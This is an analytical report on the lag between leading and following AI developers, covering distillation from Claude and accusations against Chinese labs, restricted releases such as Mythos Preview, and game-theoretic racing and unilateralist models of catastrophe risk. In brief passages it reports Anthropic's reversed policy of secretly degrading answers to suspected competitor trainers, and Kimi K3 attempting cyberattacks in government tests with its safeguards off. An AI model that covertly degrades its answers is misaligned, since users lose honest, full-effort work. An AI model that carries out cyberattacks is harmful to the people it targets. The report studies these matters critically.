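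The delay between training and release isn't always longer now than it used to be. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but about 21 months after its training ended. Lags measured from release were therefore underestimates in the past too, and longer delays today may not explain why followers seem closer than they were in 2023.

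But the delay may be growing again. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the report, many employees thought the strongest were too unsafe to release, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report gave no test scores, so outsiders can't estimate this lead in months.

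If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, public measurements would become misleading, because followers would appear to catch up while the real lag might be growing. The July forecast attributes Kimi K3's apparent closeness partly to leaders already holding back their best models.

### Whether the gap opens and closes in cycles

Cloutier and colleagues think a single average hides the main pattern. They divide the history of language models into three eras. In each, one developer takes the lead by introducing a new kind of ability, then others work out how it did so and catch up. The researchers chose a few benchmarks typical of each era, ran most of the tests themselves, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the leader's first model.

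The results suggest that the catch-up time roughly halves from one era to the next. The leaders also release models much more often than before, and the last column divides the catch-up time by the average time between releases.

| Era | First leading model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time to match | Leaders' average time between releases | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
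| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Followers have stayed two to three releases behind while all developers have started releasing models more often. This makes the halving of the gap less impressive. It doesn't refute the claim that the gap is shrinking, because a release may now bring a smaller improvement than it did in 2023.

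The pattern also rests on only three cases, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks after the fact. They chose Opus 4.5 for the third era because experts generally consider it the start of that era. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the era's tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. A follower that matches the first model of an era also hasn't caught up with the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week of April 2026 that Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5.

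Other measurements disagree about the trend. The lag AISI measured in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but the lag Epoch AI measured in general capabilities rose slightly. The forum study found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview, and had grown since. This is compatible with a gap that shrinks and grows in cycles, but not with followers getting steadily closer.

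Mythos Preview offers a rough test of whether the time to catch up has halved again. AISI measured some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so they could count as the start of a new era. If the time had halved again, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview within about three months, by early July. Later that month, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in the joint British and American test. GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Mythos Preview. Even if it matched Mythos Preview, that is only slightly faster than the previous era's 4.8 months, so the time didn't halve again.

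Cloutier and colleagues treat their own scores with some caution. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their tests, but SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for its daily work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the ease of training a model for public benchmarks.

### A measurement that would settle the dispute

Settling whether a few companies can stay ahead will take private tests, not more comparisons of public scores. An independent tester would have to give the same tests to the leaders' internal models and the followers' best models, and record when each company first reached each level of ability. The tester would need to choose the tests in advance, cover many kinds of work, and include tasks too hard for any current model, so that the leaders' scores had room to rise.

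For each level, the tester could then calculate the time between the first leader and the first follower reaching it, and list that gap under the date the leader got there. If no follower had reached a level yet, the tester would have to keep it in the results with a minimum gap, such as "at least five months so far". Leaving these levels out would hide the cases in which the leaders were pulling away.

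A delay that grew over several generations of models would support the view that a few companies can stay ahead, especially if the delay grew as the leaders handed more of their research to AI. A delay that stayed under a year or shrank would support the view that others can follow within months. Neither result would show whether a follower could take the lead.

AISI and CAISI are in the best position to do this. They have their own private tests and have already tested American models with the safeguards off. The companies wouldn't have to release anything, but they would have to give the testers early access and let them publish dates and scores. Publishing those would show competitors and investors how far ahead each company is, which some companies may prefer to keep secret.

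## How much the followers depend on the leaders

A lag of a few months could mean that followers are almost as good at research as the leaders, or that they are good at copying. The difference matters because leaders can make copying harder, but they can't stop a competitor from doing its own research. Followers learn from published papers, from staff who change employers, and from seeing that something is possible. They can also train on a leader's outputs, build on weights that others have released, or steal weights. Most also rely on American-designed chips.

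### Copying ideas

In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Within seven months, the team had built its own program, RoseTTAFold. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes matched the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. The team published on the same day as DeepMind's full paper, so it can't have relied on that paper.

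Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 took roughly a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses o1 took. The author had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

Followers learn which research is worth paying for by seeing what works. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that this is one reason Chinese developers achieve so much with so little money, since catching up costs less than inventing the next big method. An engineer at Moonshot gave Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, much the same explanation. A leader can hardly prevent this, because showing off a new model reveals what is possible.

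Many useful ideas come from outside the leading companies, so followers would still have this source of progress if the leaders stopped publishing. Academics did much of the work on Gated DeltaNet, which first appeared in late 2024 and lets a model keep track of long texts with less computation. By mid-2026, Moonshot was using a related design in Kimi K3. Moonshot says K3's new architecture, together with better data and training methods, made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

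Copying ideas also helps the leaders. They read academic literature and followers' papers, and the richest companies attract some researchers from universities, though some also leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. If that took three months, the leader would have three months to move on. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

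*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) looked for signs of catching up in the scores of 12 developers. The developers improved most in the abilities where they had been furthest behind the frontier. Copying would produce this pattern, but the main factor was a developer's own weakness in an ability rather than a competitor's unusual strength, so developers may simply have been working on their weak points.

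### What distillation can do

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers skills as well as ideas. In the original method, the weaker model learned the probability that the stronger one gave to every possible next word. Developers who use a closed model through its normal service usually get only the finished text, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says "training on synthetic data" is a better description of today's practice.

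A model can still learn a lot from another model's text alone if the text includes reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that could solve less than 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3%. Training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview raised it to between 52% and 55%. The reasoning helped much less on a harder set, where the model scored 12% to 16% after training on reasoning and 11% after training on answers alone.

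DeepSeek ran a larger experiment in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives the results for competition maths (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
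| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same GPQA score, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH score. A developer that cares about one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a good general model.

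Evidence about general ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

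Epoch AI's author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. If so, distillation would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. Even "several times" is uncertain, because the savings in tokens for Olmo 3 and in parameters for the mini models don't convert directly into savings in compute.

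### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

A model that trains on another model's solutions learns what good work looks like. It gets less practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which matters in a long task such as fixing a large program. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but followers have to create difficult tasks, build graders that the model can't cheat, and pay for the model's attempts.

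In *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Brand argued that distillation matters less as the reinforcement learning stage of training grows. In their view, distillation can give a model a start in a new field, perhaps saving a few months, but the strongest abilities come from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the same view, and describes outputs from frontier models as a very good way to start training a model to reason.

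The technology writer Ben Thompson instead thinks reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a follower can use a leader's model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that a big run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them all with the best closed models would be very slow and expensive. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, but it counted only about 150,000 exchanges of all kinds, less than 1% of the 20 million attempts in Lambert's low estimate for a recent run. DeepSeek could have used those grades to train a cheaper grader of its own, so they may have been valuable despite their small number.

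Researchers also don't know how to choose the best teacher. Lambert says many have tried to improve a leading open dataset by replacing its old teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with a much stronger model, but that this hasn't reliably produced better students. If so, access to a leader's newest model may help followers less than it seems.

Florian Brand argues that if distillation were enough, anyone could match Kimi K3 by training on its outputs, which are easy to get. Thinking Machines did something like this on a small scale. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, it pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. Lambert considers Inkling strong but not in the same class as K3.

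Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, shows how far a follower can get without a new pretraining run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training includes reinforcement learning but can also include distillation, so the statement doesn't settle how independent the work was.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

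On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on use in China. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert suggested.

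| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | 130 billion |

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from account and network records, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic published a summary of this evidence but not the records.

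If the figures are right, MiniMax collected about thirty times as much text from Claude as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, which is easily enough to improve a model. DeepSeek collected less than it had used for that distillation, so this campaign can't explain much of its progress. The amounts also don't match the developers' ranking. Lambert and Brand placed Moonshot and Z.ai ahead of MiniMax in July. Yet MiniMax had allegedly taken almost four times as much from Claude as Moonshot had, and Anthropic didn't mention Z.ai in its February statement.

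Others soon made similar accusations. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling American models, as Yusuf Mahmood recounted in testimony in April. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies said that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

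PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported that China's embassy called the claim "pure slander". Chinese officials were more open in private, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no firm commitment.

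Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that developers often describe the practice openly. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in 2024 that they had used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

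People disagree more about how much distillation matters than about whether it happens. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Dean Ball of OpenAI said distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that Michiel Bakker, of MIT and Google DeepMind, agreed that distillation alone could not explain it. Ball and Bakker's view is more credible because both work for companies that would benefit if people blamed copying. Anthropic, by contrast, uses accusations of distillation to argue for tighter export controls, which would hold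 back its competitors.

The accusations have led to little new law. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons.

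The US government has mostly issued threats and warnings. The White House memo proposed sharing intelligence with American AI companies and looking for ways to hold foreign developers accountable, according to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*. After Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, DW reported. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In October, Anthropic independently added technical measures that make it harder to collect Claude's reasoning.

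### Help that leaders can't easily cut off

Followers can also learn from each other. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert points out that by August, open-weight models had become good enough to serve as teachers. He suggests that they may be easier to distil from than closed models, because developers can modify them. A developer that lost access to Claude could distil from Kimi or GLM instead. Leading companies that keep their own weights private still can't withdraw the weights that other companies have released.

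Stealing a leader's weights would help a follower far more than distilling from its model, because the follower would get every ability at once. The accusations against the six Chinese companies concern outputs rather than stolen weights. But holding back a powerful model makes its weights more tempting to steal, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A leader that withheld its models without improving its security could end up helping followers more.

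Followers' dependence on chips gives power to Nvidia and the US government rather than to the leading AI companies. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. Lambert believes that Chinese developers' access to such chips, including those they use abroad, grew massively in the six to nine months before July.

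These extra chips are another possible reason followers have kept up. Chinese developers also have fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their chips for training. Some are becoming less dependent on American hardware. Brand says Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, very probably trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips.

### What would happen if leaders withheld their best models

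Epoch AI's guess about distillation allows a rough estimate of how much followers would lose. Suppose distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far. If the follower lost that advantage and its budget stayed the same, it would have to wait for better chips and algorithms to make up the difference:

extra years = ln(3) ÷ ln(annual fall in cost)

At Tadepalli's rate of algorithmic progress, which cuts the cost of a given capability 3.7-fold a year, the extra delay would be about ten months. Anson Ho guesses that progress is faster, which would make the delay about five months.

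Both figures are probably too high, because they are based on followers losing all the benefit of distillation. Followers could still use older closed models and the best open-weight ones. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects only a "temporary setback" for some developers. The setback would hurt independent companies the most, while large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

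Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview provides a weak test of this dependence. From 7 April 2026, only selected organisations could use the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. During those nine weeks, Chinese developers had no legitimate way to train on outputs from an Anthropic model at that level.

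Their progress didn't visibly stall. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after Fable 5 came out, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 surpassed its cyber abilities a month later. GLM-5.3, whose cyber abilities Anthropic compared to those of Mythos Preview, followed on 14 August, sooner than the earlier trend suggested.

But this sequence also fits the view that followers depend on the leaders' public models. At the end of the nine weeks, according to AISI, GLM-5.2 was only about as good at short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been public since February. A Chinese model reached the level of Mythos Preview only after Fable 5 became public. Z.ai had at most nine weeks to learn from Fable 5 before it announced GLM-5.3. That is a short time, but enough to collect data and fine-tune an existing base model.

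The restriction was also too limited to be a good test. While it was in place, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another big advance in cyber ability. A company that withholds its model while a competitor sells a similar one gives up income without cutting followers off. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment.

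A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model with equal compute and reinforcement learning, one on data from the best closed models and the other on data from the best open-weight models, then test both on private tasks. The difference in scores would show how much access to the leaders' models improves a follower's model. A follower could run this experiment more realistically than a university, but would have little reason to publish the result.

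Anthropic's October measures could become a natural experiment in how much followers depend on Claude. If the measures work and followers relied heavily on Claude, the developers that used it most should progress more slowly, especially in coding and agent work. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon after the measures to be a test. The comparison would fail if the developers switched to OpenAI's or Google's models.

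The clearest test would be for all the leaders to withhold their best models for a year or more while testers kept measuring those models privately. Followers that depended on copying would fall further behind and stay there. If they only needed a few months to replace the data they had been getting from the leaders' models, the lag would grow and then shrink. Withholding would also reduce the leaders' income, which might slow their own progress, and the testers would have to measure that effect separately.

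## Whether more developers make AI safer or more dangerous

If followers can keep up even without access to the leaders' models, many developers will have powerful AI. Some people expect this to make AI more dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Others are more afraid of a few companies controlling the strongest AI, with nobody able to check their work or stand up to them.

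### Competitors that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

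A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A large μ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All n teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

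se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own ability, and when each team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 0.5, which means each team values a rival's success half as much as its own.

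| Teams | Teams know no abilities, μ = 1 | Teams know only their own, μ = 1 | Teams know only their own, μ = 5 | Teams know everyone's, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 17% | 38% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column except the fourth. There, only the less able teams cut corners, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams. But more rivals also make each team less careful, and with ten teams this effect outweighs the first. Extra teams therefore make the race safer only if ability matters a lot, teams can't see each other's abilities, and there aren't too many teams.

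The last column is probably closest to the present, since companies can test each other's released models. In that version, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. More teams raise the risk because the best two of ten are usually closer together than the best two of three. A team far behind the second makes no difference, so DeepSeek would put little pressure on Anthropic as long as OpenAI is closer behind.

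The model ends when the first team finishes, so it doesn't cover a follower that builds an equally powerful AI six months later with worse precautions. It also assumes that teams can't agree to slow down together. In this model, knowing more about competitors increases the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to hold back. The first model's assumption that teams can't agree to slow down may explain the difference.

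### How the number of competitors affects their speed

Gan's own model lets companies choose how fast to go. It covers the period from the first AI that automates the engineering work of AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. With N companies, each accepts another month of delay only if going that much slower would reduce the total hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least:

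Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The discount rate r (0.25% a month) represents impatience. N multiplies it because each company counts only its own share of the danger. The second part comes from competition, where κ measures how much a head start helps a company win the market and π is the market prize as a share of everything the companies have at stake. Gan's values give 5.0% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, so each extra competitor makes the others less willing to wait.

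| Companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

With one company, the formula reduces to r, as it does under a common rule. In this model, a single developer would therefore be as cautious as several developers required to keep to the same pace.

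Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set κ so that three companies would race at that speed. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than the percentages, which aren't forecasts. Gan also tries a version in which every new company adds its own danger. In that version, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases with up to five companies.

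Sharing capability findings could keep additional companies from intensifying the race. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead. Each company's research would also speed up all the others, so each company would have to take the whole danger into account. Gan finds that the companies would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, the leaders keep many methods private, and even open-weight developers publish only after a delay. Gan's result also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings without sharing their own.

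Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect a loss on average. Consolidation helps in some versions of the model, but two firms can be enough for a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models exactly two firms and finds that under some conditions both always race, even though a disaster would end the profits of both.

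These are all theoretical results. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people raced each other, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing.

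The experiment didn't confirm the researchers' original hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that an unsafe choice by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafe in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less consistent. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, a repeat experiment is needed to confirm them. Every game also had just two players, so the experiment can't show what adding a third would change.

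Some real decisions fit this pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July, and some have made pausing depend on what competitors do. Governments reason similarly. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Chinese developers were months behind at the time, so even followers that put little commercial pressure on the leaders can give politicians a reason not to slow down. But companies and governments may also use competition as an excuse for what they wanted to do anyway.

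### When one careless developer is enough

More developers could be dangerous even if none of them were racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take a step that affects the whole group, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is actually harmful, the chance that at least one of n people gets it wrong and goes ahead is:

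1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of recklessly releasing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers (1 − 0.95³), 40% with ten, and 64% with twenty.

The 5% is only an illustration. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. If the harm from a step is about the same size as the typical error in judging it, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

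The same formula applies to a pause that works only if every developer joins. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of refusing, the pause has a 40% chance of failing.

The formula assumes that developers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they read the same research and use similar tests. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the risk of a reckless release would be 5% no matter how many developers there were. But one company's release can push competitors to release their own models, which would make the risk higher than the formula gives. The formula also counts only whether at least one reckless release happens, although a second model with the same abilities might add little harm to the first.

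Mistakes matter most when nobody can undo them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they would do little harm. The weights of an open model, like the rabbits, are practically impossible to recall once released. But acting alone has sometimes turned out well, and as *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out, even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice against it.

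### How careful the followers are

The risk from extra developers also depends on how careful they are. In the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to carry out cyberattacks or write code that exploits software flaws. The test doesn't show how much better the American models' safeguards would have worked, because the testers had switched them off.

Kimi K3's limited ability made this less dangerous. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious result, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. Still, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access.

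Moonshot was more careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro and deliberately reduced the model's ability to exploit flaws. Removing an ability protects better than training a model to refuse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. Determined users may still be able to train the ability back in.

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The "existential safety" column shows each company's grade for how well it is preparing for extreme risks from future AI.

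| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The three leaders have the three best grades, and most of the followers are far below them. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek did worse than in the winter edition, while Meta improved. The index recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral publish a full safety framework, which explains how a company will recognise and handle serious risks. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It didn't grade Moonshot, which had one of the strongest open-weight models.

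These grades partly measure how much companies publish. A company that tests carefully but says little about it could get a bad grade, and the institute had to trust companies' own reports. It gave the reviewers background on Chinese regulation to reduce bias, but only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, answered its survey.

Well-funded American companies can also get poor grades. xAI, for example, scored below two Chinese companies. Even the leaders' grades are poor, and no company got better than a D+ for existential safety. The leaders have also had serious incidents in 2026, so having only a few developers wouldn't guarantee that they were careful.

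### The danger of a few companies in control

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But Konwinski thinks efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands are letting a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research they can do, a danger that people who worry about misuse have overlooked.

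Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. He is less bothered by the policy than by Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make that decision. He thinks many of the people who run these companies are thoughtful, but that "good intentions are not a governance system".

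He also argues that concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes. If only a few companies understand the strongest models and all use similar methods, they may all miss the same problem.

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), academic computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez warn that policymakers get most of their expert advice from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Those companies could use real safety concerns to argue for rules that also keep competitors out. They compare this with nuclear weapons. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and oppose official policy. Asawa and Gonzalez think fewer outsiders understand today's best AI systems.

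They also worry that if most businesses and public services depend on AI from two or three companies, a failure or policy change at one of them could affect a large part of the economy.

None of these writers wants every model released without limits. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that nobody can yet enforce safeguards on an open-weight model once people download it. They want new public-interest institutions that share knowledge responsibly, while Konwinski wants a well-funded "research commons" with frontier-scale computing power.

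The case against concentration relies more on historical comparisons than on measurements. Nobody has shown how much damage a few companies' control of AI has done so far, or how much more a dozen companies would have noticed. The lack of measurements isn't a reason to dismiss the case, because the worst outcome its supporters fear, a company too powerful to hold to account, might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure it.

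### The least careful developer or the most powerful one

People disagree partly because they treat everyone who can judge a model as someone who can also release it. Suppose three developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking a model is safe. The chance that they release it by mistake is 14% if any of them can release it alone, but 0.7% if they decide by majority. Adding independent experts makes a shared decision safer, but when each can act alone, it raises the chance that one releases an unsafe model. Konwinski's commons could add experts without adding another competitor for first place, since he doesn't expect it to match the biggest companies' budgets. But if it published powerful models or the methods behind them, it would also help less careful developers.

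People also disagree about where the worst harm would come from. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the least careful developer matters most, but if the main danger is that a company or government uses AI to take control of others, the most powerful one does. The danger of losing control of an AI depends on both, because it will probably appear first at the leading developers, but others may reach the same point later with weaker precautions.

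The two sides also disagree about whether a large gap between leaders and followers is good. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big lead is good because the leader can take precautions without losing. People who fear concentrated power see the same lead as the problem, since a competitor too far behind can't act as a counterweight. A big lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful, and none of the racing models can show that a real company would.

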